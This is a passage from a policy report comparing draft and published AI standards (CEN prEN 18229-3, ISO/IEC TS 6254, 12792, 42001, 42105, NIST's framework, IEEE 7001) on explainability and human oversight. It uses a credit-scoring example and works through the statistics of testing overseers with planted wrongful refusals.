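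The draft's section on automation bias covers both awareness and testing in less than a page, since the section on interpreting outputs also starts on page 21. One sentence could set a strict test, such as requiring a provider to mix 20 wrong outputs into 200 cases and report how many of them trained overseers catch. But there is little room to explain how to choose the errors, how to keep overseers from guessing that they are being tested, and how many errors they have to catch, so the draft may leave those choices to the provider.

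### Interpretation and override

The section on interpreting outputs is about a page long and covers "Output interpretation support for designated persons" and training material. Its title includes the phrase "interpretation tools", which comes from Article 14. No heading in the draft refers to explanations, explainability or faithfulness. Any rule requiring a list of factors to match what the model did would have to be in this section or in Part 2.

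"Support" could mean several things. The risk note on a score of 54 would support interpretation in NIST's sense, but it wouldn't show the officer that the model had misread the gaps between the translator's payments. If the text accepts either a note like this or an explanation that reveals such errors, the provider will probably offer whichever is cheaper, which is likely to be the note.

The section on intervention functions should be easier to test. It has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. These correspond closely to the last two abilities in Article 14. A tester can override a refusal and see whether the letter stays unsent, and two testers would nearly always agree on the result. The test would expose the broken stop buttons that Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, but it wouldn't show whether the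 officer knows when to intervene.

The draft is most detailed on remote biometric identification, where the Act is already specific. That section (pages 24 to 26) has clauses on blocking unreviewed identifications and on the reviewers' independence and competence. No heading covers the competence of other overseers. Their preparation seems to depend on the provider's training material and on what the Act requires of deployers.

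That fits the draft's scope, which according to DIN is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted the standards to bind deployers too, but the draft covers deployers indirectly, through clauses on what a provider has to specify for them. One clause, "Limitations on residual risk", might stop the software company from leaving a serious problem it has identified, such as poor results for freelancers, entirely to the bank's officers. Part 3's account of residual risk will presumably come from a companion standard, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which is also still a draft and went to enquiry in May.

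Anyone with the full text of Part 3 should probably start with the table in its last annex, which matches the clauses to the Act. If the table lists the clause on testing for automation bias as part of what Article 14 requires, a provider that wants the full presumption of conformity can't skip it. Otherwise, the clause may have little legal effect, even if the test is good.

### Who can read the draft

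The draft costs from €105.20 in Germany, according to DIN. During an enquiry, people can often read a draft without buying it. CEN (2025) surveyed its members and found that all of them make drafts available to anyone who asks and that 31 (91%) have an online platform for comments. The Greek standards body put the text of prEN 18286 on its platform, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* lets visitors read Part 3 and comment on it. That page shows four comments, few for a document that could affect every high-risk system sold in the EU, although organisations may also comment by email or through committees.

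Access to finished standards is disputed. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the request warns CEN and CENELEC that people may ask to see the standards they write for the AI Act. The drafting has also drawn criticism. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in November 2026. An earlier complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on JTC 21 are. These questions also affect the bank's officer, because the committee decides in private how much an overseer must understand.

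### A standard that failed its first vote

Only one of the standards written for high-risk AI has got through so far, and with difficulty. In the enquiry on prEN 18286, the quality management standard, countries had from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 to vote and comment, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft missed the required level of support, both in the number of members in favour and in the population they represented. It also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed responses, and in March the working group met in London for five days to deal with objections to them.

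The standard still came out the same year. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated on 21 October 2026, gives October as the publication date, but Portail Qualité already listed the standard as published in July. The two dates may refer to different steps in the process. They put publication about six to nine months after the enquiry closed. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal, so publication was not the last step.

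Part 3 could take more or less time than prEN 18286, the quality management standard. Most large companies already have quality management procedures, but the experts on JTC 21 have no comparable practice to copy when they write a test for automation bias. However, Part 3 might qualify for a shortcut that prEN 18286 lost by failing its vote. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a secondary summary, says CEN and CENELEC allow a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, with the aim of delivering the standards by the end of 2026. The shortcut would save months if Part 3 passed, but it would also remove a chance to catch a badly worded clause.

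### Where the drafts stand

The Part 3 draft came out in Britain on 30 July 2026, according to BSI, and in Germany on 7 August. The German comment period closed on 7 October. The European vote may have closed a little later, since 12 weeks from the British date would end on 22 October. No result appears to be public. European Parliament Research's overview lists all the standards for high-risk systems as still under development, except the one on quality management.

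Part 2, on transparency, seems to be further behind. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, but gives no date for an enquiry. Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July. Part 2 should specify how transparent a system must be for a bank to interpret it.

These delays are the latest of several. The 2022 draft request set a deadline of 31 January 2025. The request that the Commission made in May 2023 allowed until April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The June 2025 request then gave them until 31 August, only ten weeks away, and they missed that too. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 their technical board stopped registering new AI projects that weren't linked to the Commission's request, so that the committee could concentrate on the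 overdue ones. CEN and CENELEC themselves call the standards "long-overdue" in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

If Part 3 takes as long after its enquiry as EN 18286 did, it will come out between spring and summer 2027, and the Commission will then have to assess it. The rules for credit scoring start to apply on 2 December 2027, so the software company might have only a few months to redesign its screens, test its customers' officers and rewrite its instructions. The June 2025 request expires before then, on 28 February 2027, and the Commission may have to extend it again. Articles 13 and 14 will apply in December even if the standards aren't ready. Without them, the software company would have to show for itself that the officer can interpret a score of 54, and it could use a draft of Part 3 only as evidence of what experts consider good practice.

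## What do the international standards and the NIST framework say?

While the European standards are unfinished, the software company can turn to international documents. Most come from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) reports that the committee has 49 national bodies as full members and more than 800 experts, with 40 documents published and 61 more in progress. NIST and IEEE, an international association of engineers, have published others. Nearly all of these documents encourage companies to explain their systems or disclose information about them, but an assessor could fail the credit-scoring system against very few of them, because few contain requirements detailed enough to show whether a system meets them.

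### What "Technical Specification" means

SC 42's main document on explaining AI is ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). TS stands for Technical Specification, a type of document that doesn't necessarily list measurable properties. ISO and IEC committees generally use it when the technology is still developing or when they can't yet agree on a full International Standard.

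International Standards and Technical Specifications differ mainly in how they are approved. According to ISO's monthly bulletin (ISO, 2026), a draft International Standard needs the support of at least 75% of the national members that vote, and a final draft has to pass a second vote on the same terms. A Technical Specification needs less agreement and can become an International Standard later. For example, SC 42 is considering that step for its specifications on functional safety.

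A Technical Specification may or may not contain strict requirements, so a buyer has to read its scope to find out. TS 6254 "describes approaches and methods" and "provides guidance" on when they apply. The software company can follow that guidance well or badly, but an assessor can't fail it because the guidance sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", with a note that it can be detailed or general. A requirement could therefore be as general as "The officer shall understand the score".

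### TS 6254: whose objectives?

TS 6254 starts with the people who want explanations. It covers ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors, regulators, users and the people a system affects, whom ISO and IEC call AI subjects. The loan officer is a user, and the translator is an AI subject.

ISO/IEC give several reasons why users want explanations. Users want reassurance that the system's decisions are appropriate and won't harm anyone, and they may also want to keep human control and be able to intervene. They also want to justify their own actions to others, or to learn something about their field. One example is a doctor who considers overruling a diagnostic tool because its diagnosis is unusual.

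TS 6254 lists "identifying the causes of an incorrect decision" and "strengthening the confidence in the system" as things explainability can help achieve, but these aims can conflict. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can therefore strengthen an officer's confidence while making a wrongful refusal harder to catch. ISO and IEC advise readers to be clear about the objective, because an explanation's usefulness depends on who receives it and what they do with it. But a provider that chose confidence as its objective would still be following this guidance.

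The passage on loan applicants raises a similar problem. ISO and IEC observe that several paths often lead from input to output, and that an explanation can pick out the inputs an applicant controls. Such an explanation can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how to get a loan next year, and the translator could act on advice such as "Reduce your debts." Shown to the officer, the same sentence would direct attention away from the income gap, where the mistake is. The company would need two explanations of the same refusal, and only the officer's would have to follow the model closely.

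### TS 6254: methods and evaluation

A large part of TS 6254 is a catalogue. One clause classifies what people need from an explanation, including its scope, depth and completeness and the expertise of its audience. The forms it lists range from numbers and text to interactive tools. Another clause spends about 25 pages on the methods themselves, which fall into four families:

- **Empirical analysis** studies the system's behaviour, for example by examining its errors or removing parts of it.
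- **Post hoc methods** explain a model after training, either for one prediction or as a whole.
- **Inherently interpretable components** include models that people can read, such as the bank's points table.
- **Architecture- and task-driven methods** build explanation into the design, for example by having the system produce a rationale along with its answer.

A company could use this catalogue to work out that a loan officer, who knows lending but not machine learning, needs an explanation of one refusal and a tool for trying out changes. This helps designers, but the company still chooses from the catalogue's range of methods and can pick a factor list because it is cheap.

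ISO and IEC also discuss explainability throughout a system's life, from inception to retirement. At several stages, they discuss the component that produces explanations separately from how explanations can help with the work of that stage. During testing, for instance, the company would check whether the factor list works and could also use it to look for faults in the network. Deployment, monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation, which are the stages at which an overseer works, together take up about one page.

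Clause 7.4.2 of TS 6254, "Evaluation of the explainability component", is about two pages long and comes under testing before deployment. The standard also defines a property that an evaluator could measure, behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. The definition contains no formula, but the simplest measure would be a percentage.

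Suppose the explanations on the bank's screen amount to a rule that refuses anyone with more than two months without income. The company applies the rule to 200 past files, 20 of them from freelancers, and compares the results with the network's. They match in 188 files, or 94%. Ten of the 12 mismatches are freelancers, so the rule matches the network for only half of the freelancers. An evaluator who reported only the 94% would miss a serious weakness in the cases that worry the officer. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the network used the income gap, because a network that relied on average monthly income might refuse the same people.

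The measure is still useful because it would expose an explanation that often contradicts the model. A testable requirement would have to specify which files to use, which groups to report separately and the lowest acceptable percentage. TS 6254 is guidance, so it can't impose any of these on a provider.

The document's last annex, "Concerns and limitations", is about four pages long. ISO and IEC make the stakeholders' objectives subject to it, so a company that quotes the objectives in its sales material should read the annex too. The annex is informative, which in ISO's terms means that it sets no requirements.

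SC 42 is also writing a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. According to ISO, the part on verification and validation was open for voting until 24 September 2026. None of the titles in the committee's plan mentions explanations, although the parts on testing machine-learning systems could cover them.

### ISO/IEC 12792: what to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 is a full International Standard, published in November 2025. ISO/IEC describe it as a taxonomy of information, meant to help organisations of any kind identify what their stakeholders need to know about a system. It has four levels, and each could tell the bank something about the translator's case:

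| Level | Examples of information | What it might reveal about the translator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society, workers, consumers and the environment | Who bears the cost of a wrongful refusal |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, logging, human factors | That the company advises against using the score alone for irregular earners |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, correctness | That the model counts months without a payment |
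| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases and limitations of the data | That few past borrowers were freelancers |

This information concerns the system as a whole and doesn't explain why one applicant got 54, but it could still help the officer find the mistake more than a generic factor list would. If the model-level entry shows that the system counts months without a payment, an officer who knows how freelancers get paid can see the problem before opening the file.

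The standard is also modular. If the bank replaced its scoring network with an agent built on another company's language model, the provider could refer to that company's description of the model and write its own account of the whole system. It could leave out anything about the language model that didn't affect lending. This saves work, but the provider could wrongly judge an important limitation irrelevant and omit it.

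ISO and IEC leave much to the organisation, stating that the taxonomy's elements "do not necessarily apply to all use cases and systems". Some may be inappropriate to disclose, such as proprietary source code, and some may not exist, such as a comparison with alternatives when the system is the first of its kind. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each element to choose a suitable level of transparency. A software company might decide that the features its model uses are commercially sensitive and leave them out. An assessor could criticise that decision, but the taxonomy sets no minimum that it would breach.

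CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as a European standard, but that alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a company's own objectives

Unlike the other standards, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements that a company can fail to meet. They cover the organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it controls its work on AI. According to iTeh Standards, ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI-based products and services, so a software company and a bank could both adopt it. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the requirements, and SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, has since published requirements for the auditors.

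Explainability has a minor place in the standard. An informative annex lists transparency and explainability among the objectives that an organisation might consider. The software company could decide that accuracy and security matter more and still get its certificate.

A normative annex to ISO 42001 lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with AI risks, on subjects such as reporting concerns, defining responsibilities and giving users the information they need. HackerNoon's *Global AI Compliance Begins With ISO 42001* notes that organisations don't have to implement every control but must justify including or excluding each one in a Statement of Applicability. An auditor can therefore fail a company that ignored a control without giving a reason, but this check doesn't establish whether the company's officers understood what was on their screens.

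A company that chooses explainability as an objective must meet further requirements under the standard. It must monitor the objective and, where practicable, make it measurable. Suppose the software company's objective is for 90% of loan officers to be able to name the input that lowered a score the most. It tests 50 officers, and 38 (76%) succeed. The auditor could ask what the company did about the shortfall. The company wouldn't lose its certificate just for missing the target, but it might for failing to measure the result or respond to it.

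This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to promise "appropriate explanations", which is fairly safe, instead of setting a precise target that would expose them to difficult questions. A certificate covers how a company manages its AI and isn't a guarantee of any particular product, so a bank comparing suppliers should ask for the objectives behind it.

### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance on human oversight

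SC 42 has also been preparing a document specifically about overseers. DIN lists it as ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft International Standard that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. The British catalogue labels BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) "Current" and "Published", but the letters DC in its reference number mean that BSI published it as a draft for comment.

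The final version of ISO/IEC 42105 may take a while. ISO's July 2026 bulletin doesn't list it as a new standard or as a final draft under vote. That rules out publication in July but not in another month, so buyers may want to check ISO's catalogue.

The international text won't be binding when it is published, because its title describes it as guidance. The European draft on the same subject, prEN 18229-3, contains both requirements and guidance, according to StandICT.eu. A bank could give the international text some force by writing parts of it into its contract with the software company or into its own rules for officers. An internal auditor could then check the bank against those rules, if they were specific enough.

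### NIST's framework and playbook

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary document for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It describes the outcomes that should be achieved under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Under Measure 2.9, the outcome on explanation, "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented", and people interpret the system's output within its context, to inform responsible use and governance. These two parts follow NIST's distinction between mechanism and meaning.

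Measure 2.9 doesn't specify who explains the model to whom. The software company's engineers could write a thorough report on the network, and the bank's risk department could write the note on what a score of 54 predicts. Both could reasonably claim to have achieved the outcome, even if no loan officer ever saw either document.

The NIST framework covers human oversight and explainability in separate outcomes. Under Map 3.5, organisations define, assess and document their processes for oversight, and under Map 3.4 they do the same for making operators proficient. A careful bank would connect these with Measure 2.9 by asking whether its explanations help trained officers intervene, which the framework allows but doesn't require. NIST also does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so the framework sets no minimum share of wrongful refusals that officers must catch.

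NIST's online playbook is more practical. For Measure 2.9, it suggests using inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and rule-based models, where possible, which is close to Rudin's position. It also suggests testing explanations before deployment with users and people the system may affect. Because explanations can misrepresent a complex system, it recommends checking them for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness.

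A bank that did all this would learn a good deal about its factor list. But NIST describes the playbook as a set of suggestions from which organisations can choose, not as a checklist or a sequence of steps. The playbook also mentions fidelity but does not specify how to measure it, and the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compared can conflict.

In 2024, NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. Under Measure 2.9, the profile suggests explanation techniques such as counterfactual prompts and gradient-based attributions, but these would be of limited use to an officer reviewing 40 actions taken by an agent.

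In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Measure 2.9, the outcome on explanation, covers none of those subjects, so a revision limited to them would leave it as it was in 2023.

### NIST's four principles

NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is a research report that NIST published in September 2021. Broniatowski was one of its authors. It addresses people who build and study explainable systems, and it separates qualities that the other documents often run together. Applied to the translator's refusal, the principles are:

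- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output. A factor list beside the score of 54 is enough.
- **Meaningful.** The intended audience can understand the explanation. The officer has to be able to follow the list.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output. If the list puts debts at the top and the network actually relied on the income gap, the system breaks this principle.
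- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. If it had learned from almost no freelancers, it should flag the translator's file and leave the decision to a person.

The first principle is deliberately weak, in that a system can satisfy it with an explanation that is wrong or unintelligible. The next two principles rule out such explanations. Three principles are clearer than a single demand for "explainability", because a provider has to show separately that an explanation exists, that its audience understands it and that it is true.

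The last principle may be the most useful to an overseer, although it doesn't concern explanation. NIST gives the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. The system should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming the species that matches best. Similarly, the bank's system would flag applicants unlike those in its training data.

The report also surveys explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, but doesn't set a threshold for meeting any of the four principles, so "sufficient confidence" could mean 60% or 99%. An assessor could use the principles as headings for an evaluation, but would have to supply the tests and the pass marks.

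### IEEE 7001: grades of transparency

IEEE took another approach in IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which here include software that recommends decisions as well as robots. Its drafters wanted assessors to be able to measure and test levels of transparency, so they wrote a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings.

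Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who helped to draft it, described the levels in *IEEE P7001* (2021), shortly before IEEE approved the standard. The scale for users fits the loan officer well:

| Level | What the user gets | What the officer would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A score of 54 and no manual |
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A manual that explains the score and works through some sample applicants |
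| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice files on which to rehearse decisions |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | A button that shows which factors lowered the score |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | A way to remove the income gap and see the new score |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | A screen that adjusts its explanation as the officer works through the file |

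If the software company supplies the manual, the practice files and the factor list, but no way to rerun the model, its system reaches level 3. The company must add the rerun function to reach level 4. This matters for the translator because the officer could then test whether the refusal depended on the income gap.

A system fails this test if it lacks the feature that a level describes, and two assessors would usually agree on whether a feature such as a button is present. The standard doesn't assign one level to every system, so the buyer or the developer has to decide which level each group needs. Once the bank's contract specifies level 4 for users, the bank can reject a product that doesn't let its officers try out changes.

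The grades measure what the company provides, not what the officer understands. If one supplier offers a points table in a manual and another offers a neural network with a LIME list on request, the table might earn only level 1, because the system doesn't explain its decisions on request, while the network earns level 3. Yet the officer can read the exact reason for the 54 from the table and may get a misleading one from LIME. The drafters defined transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a decision, so a false explanation shouldn't count. But an assessor who only checks that the system produces a list won't notice if the list is wrong.

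A good grade for one group also doesn't guarantee a good grade for the others. The bank's system could reach level 4 for officers and 0 for investigators if it kept no record of its actions. The translator probably belongs with the general public, since she never uses the system. A level 4 for officers therefore wouldn't mean that anyone had told her anything.

### The documents compared

A document can define explainability carefully and name dozens of methods without giving an assessor anything to test. The last column of the table shows what an assessor could use to find that a system or company has failed.

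| Document | Status | Definition given? | Method named? | Threshold or test given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Published Technical Specification; guidance | Yes, of explainability | Yes, many | Guidance on evaluation, with no binding threshold |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Published International Standard, also adopted in Europe | Yes, of transparency | No; it classifies information to disclose | No minimum level of disclosure |
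| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Published International Standard; auditors can certify organisations | Through ISO/IEC 22989 | No | Requirements for management, but none for the quality of explanations |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft in November 2025; guidance | Not final | Not final | No binding test, since it is guidance |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 and playbook | Voluntary framework and suggestions | Yes, of both terms | Yes, in the playbook | Suggests testing fidelity and other properties, without thresholds |
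| NISTIR 8312 | Research report | Yes, of four principles | Yes, in a survey of methods | No |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published standard; voluntary | Yes, of transparency | Names kinds of explanation, but not how to compute them | Yes, levels 0 to 5 for each group, based on which features are present |

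## Why do standards name these properties without saying how to meet them, and could they say more?

A standards committee could write a clause that any two assessors would apply the same way. For example, it could require trained loan officers to overturn at least 80% of the wrongful refusals that a tester plants among their files. None of the published standards described so far contains such a clause. IEEE 7001 comes closest, but it grades the features a company supplies rather than what people achieve with them. Committees may have several reasons for leaving out such a clause, some much better than others.

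### Reasons for leaving the test out

Understanding depends on the audience. The software company's engineers may follow a factor list that means nothing to the officer, so no committee can declare a given list understandable. But a standard can require the company to name the audience and test the list on it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, similarly recommends in its human factors guidance that manufacturers test separately with each group of users whose characteristics would affect how they handle a device, such as professionals and lay people.

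The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious obstacle. Shanklin and colleagues proved that measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations in opposite orders, so a committee that picked one measure would be voting on a question that researchers have not settled. However, a committee can measure oversight without measuring explanations, by counting the wrong refusals that officers catch, whatever is on their screens. People would still have to agree on which refusals are wrong. That is easy if the system misread a bank statement and hard if the complaint is about fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

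Explanation methods also change quickly, so a standard that named one could soon be out of date. This is a good reason not to name one, but people's ability to read a screen changes much more slowly. IEC 62366-1, the main standard on making medical devices safe to use, came out in 2015. A 2020 amendment dealt with 22 issues and made no fundamental change to the standard's process, according to its American edition, AAMI's *Medical devices* (2020).

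Standards bodies generally try to be neutral between technologies, since the same clause may have to cover a points table, a neural network and an agent. They should therefore prefer tests of results, because a count of caught errors favours no technology. But such tests are harder to require in Europe, where the European Commission reviews harmonised standards against a checklist which says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The number of errors officers catch depends partly on the bank's training and workload. A clause could probably satisfy the rule by having the software company test its screens on people who resemble the bank's officers, but that test would reveal little about the bank.

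Finally, committees work by consensus. The Commission describes standardisation as private, "market driven and consensus-based". A company that wants a light duty and a consumer group that wants a strict one can both accept the word "appropriate", because each can interpret it in its own way. Time pressure makes such compromises more tempting, and the AI standards are overdue. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed them up. But consensus can still produce demanding standards. All 26 ISO members that voted on IEC 62366-1 approved it, although it requires manufacturers to evaluate how people use their devices. It sets no threshold for passing, so consensus may better explain why standards lack thresholds than why they lack tests.

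### What vagueness costs

Suppose three companies offer the bank a credit-scoring system, and a standard requires each to "support interpretation of the output". One company submits a survey in which 90% of officers found its explanations helpful. Another reports that its factor lists score 0.9 on a measure of faithfulness it chose itself. The third planted 20 wrongful refusals among test files and reports that officers caught 12. An assessor can't rank these systems because the figures measure different things. The third company looks worst, although only its figure indicates how often the bank's officers will miss a mistake, so the vague clause discourages companies from submitting the most useful kind of evidence.

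Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They are particularly concerned about audits in which a company justifies its arrangements afterwards, since it can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one. They also note that when the rules are vague, a small business without a compliance department may avoid using AI because it can't tell whether it would be breaking the law.

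The problem is most serious if the clause is part of a harmonised standard. The software company, which assesses its own system, could write a page on how to read the score and conclude that it had met the clause. Authorities would then presume that the officer can interpret a score of 54, even if nobody had checked. They could still challenge the company, but would have to find the evidence themselves.

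The Commission's checklist is supposed to prevent standards from naming properties without saying how to meet them. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. When about a dozen officials applied it to all the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements. Standards should also avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably, so drafters can't just copy "correctly interpret" from Article 14, and they must be careful about defining it. Specifying a test might be the safest way to make the phrase concrete.

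### The case for leaving the method open

A committee that wrote a specific method into a standard could easily choose a bad one. Guided backpropagation produces clear, convincing heatmaps, but Adebayo and colleagues found that they barely changed when parts of the network were randomized. If a standard had already required these heatmaps, providers would have had to keep supplying them until the committee agreed on an amendment, and a provider with a better method would have had to supply both.

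Requiring a process may also suit varied uses better than requiring a feature. Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation writes down, for each layer of oversight, which signals people monitor, how often, how they decide and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. When they completed it for the hiring case, they found that responsibility might get lost between two officially designated overseers, even though the arrangement would have satisfied a rule that only required two overseers.

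Pass marks have drawbacks too. If a standard listed the errors that testers would plant, providers could train officers to spot exactly those errors. A single pass mark for all uses would also be hard to defend, because missing a tumour is worse than missing a slightly unfair credit limit.

These are good reasons to leave the design of explanations open, but weaker reasons to leave out a test. A company that invented a better method than LIME would gain from a common test, since it could show that officers caught more mistakes with its method. A standard could also require providers to run the test and publish the result without setting a single pass mark.

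### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been trained, has been told about the tendency to trust the system too much, and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but an overseer who approves whatever appears on the screen could still meet every item.

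*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into guiding questions for recruitment systems, and the questions show how uneven such lists can be. One is whether more than one person oversees each case, which two auditors would nearly always answer the same way. Another is whether the interface is "designed to support effective oversight and reduce automation bias", which restates the law's aim as a question and leaves the auditor to decide what counts as a yes. Even the clearer question has limits, because the hiring arrangement that Gaube and colleagues examined would have passed it.

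In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the system in the right cases. Researchers could also compare several kinds of explanation to see which helped most. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments take money and expertise in human behaviour, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. For example, someone driving with an automated system needs to stay alert for hours, while someone overseeing hiring may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the experiment, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

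They suggest combining the two approaches, with an experiment if the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result about the wrong thing, and the experiment would then be skipped. A signed training record shows that the officer attended the course, but not whether the officer would notice the translator's income gap. It would be better to choose the method by the type of requirement, inspecting the override button and testing whether people know when to press it.

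### What medical-device makers have to do

IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (IEC, 2015), is a useful model because it leaves the design to the manufacturer but requires an evaluation of how people use the device. Under the standard, the manufacturer describes the intended users and their working conditions, identifies mistakes they could make with the device, and selects the situations in which a mistake could cause harm. It improves the design through early evaluations, then carries out a final "summative" evaluation to obtain objective evidence that people can use the device safely. The standard lists user tests and expert reviews among the techniques for such evaluations.

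One of its clauses would suit explanations well. A manufacturer that relies on warnings or instructions to reduce a risk must determine that the intended users can perceive and understand them, and that the warnings or instructions support correct use where those users will work. A similar clause for credit scoring would require the software company to find out whether officers notice the factor list, understand it and make better decisions with it.

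The standard also ranks the ways manufacturers should consider reducing risk, with safer design first, protective measures second, and information for users last. The FDA explains that information comes last because people have to remember it or look it up, and what they learn in training fades. An explanation on a screen is mostly information for users. By this ranking, the software company should first stop its model from treating the gaps between a freelancer's payments as lost income. If it can't, it should hold back refusals for unusual applicants. Relying on an officer to notice the problem in a factor list would come last.

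The FDA's guidance, which isn't binding, is more specific than the standard about how to test. It recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users and generally excludes the manufacturer's employees. Participants should get the same training as real users and then, after some time has passed, use the final design in realistic conditions. The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand. If participants make dangerous mistakes and the manufacturer responds with better instructions or more training, it has to supply data showing that the change works.

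But a test with 15 people can't establish how often users make a mistake. The test is meant to find faults in the design, and the FDA says it isn't meant to judge a device against numerical criteria. The FDA bases the number 15 on a study of one piece of software, in which samples of 15 people found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Samples of five sometimes found only 55%. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of 15 participants runs into it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%, but the chance falls to 54% if the problem affects one user in twenty.

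Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, argue that no number of testers fixed in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment. According to the handbook chapter *What is an appropriate sample size?*, other regulators that recognise the standard don't specify a sample size. Slides on the FDA's reasoning, hosted by the National Academies, defend the qualitative approach as less burdensome than studies with the statistical power of clinical trials, which would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

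The medical standard also has a weakness that AI standards could repeat. Assessors check compliance mainly by inspecting the manufacturer's file, and if the manufacturer has followed the process, its device is presumed acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence shows otherwise. The original edition (IEC, 2007) allowed this presumption only if the manufacturer also met the acceptance criteria in its validation plan, but the 2015 edition dropped that condition. Because manufacturers set those criteria themselves, the older rule did not guarantee quality, but it did tie the presumption to a result.

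### A test with planted errors

Detecting a wrongful refusal is simpler to score than most tasks with a medical device, because the officer either overturns the refusal or lets it stand. Suppose a tester mixes 14 wrongful refusals into 200 files and the officers catch all 14. They might really be catching only 80% of such errors and have been lucky. If each catch is independent of the others, the chance of that much luck is

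0.8¹⁴ = 0.044, or 4.4%.

Since 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%, which is below 5%, a perfect score on 14 errors supports a detection rate above 80% at 95% confidence. Thirteen errors would not be enough, since 0.8¹³ is 5.5%. To support a rate above r, the team must catch all of n errors, where n is the smallest whole number for which rⁿ is no more than 0.05. That number is 29 for a rate of 90% and 59 for a rate of 95%. The 95% confidence level means that officers whose true rate was 80% or lower would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular team's rate is above 80%.

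A small test is hard on good officers, however. A team that really catches 90% of errors would get a perfect score on 14 only 23% of the time. With more planted errors, the tester can allow some misses and still keep weak teams out:

| Errors planted | Catches needed to pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 4.4% | 23% |
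| 22 | 21 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 100 | 87 | 4.7% | 88% |

The last version is much fairer but needs more work, though perhaps still a reasonable amount. If one file in fifty contains an error, getting 100 errors takes 5,000 files. At two minutes each, that is about 167 hours, or 24 seven-hour days for one officer. A software company could spread the work over several banks.

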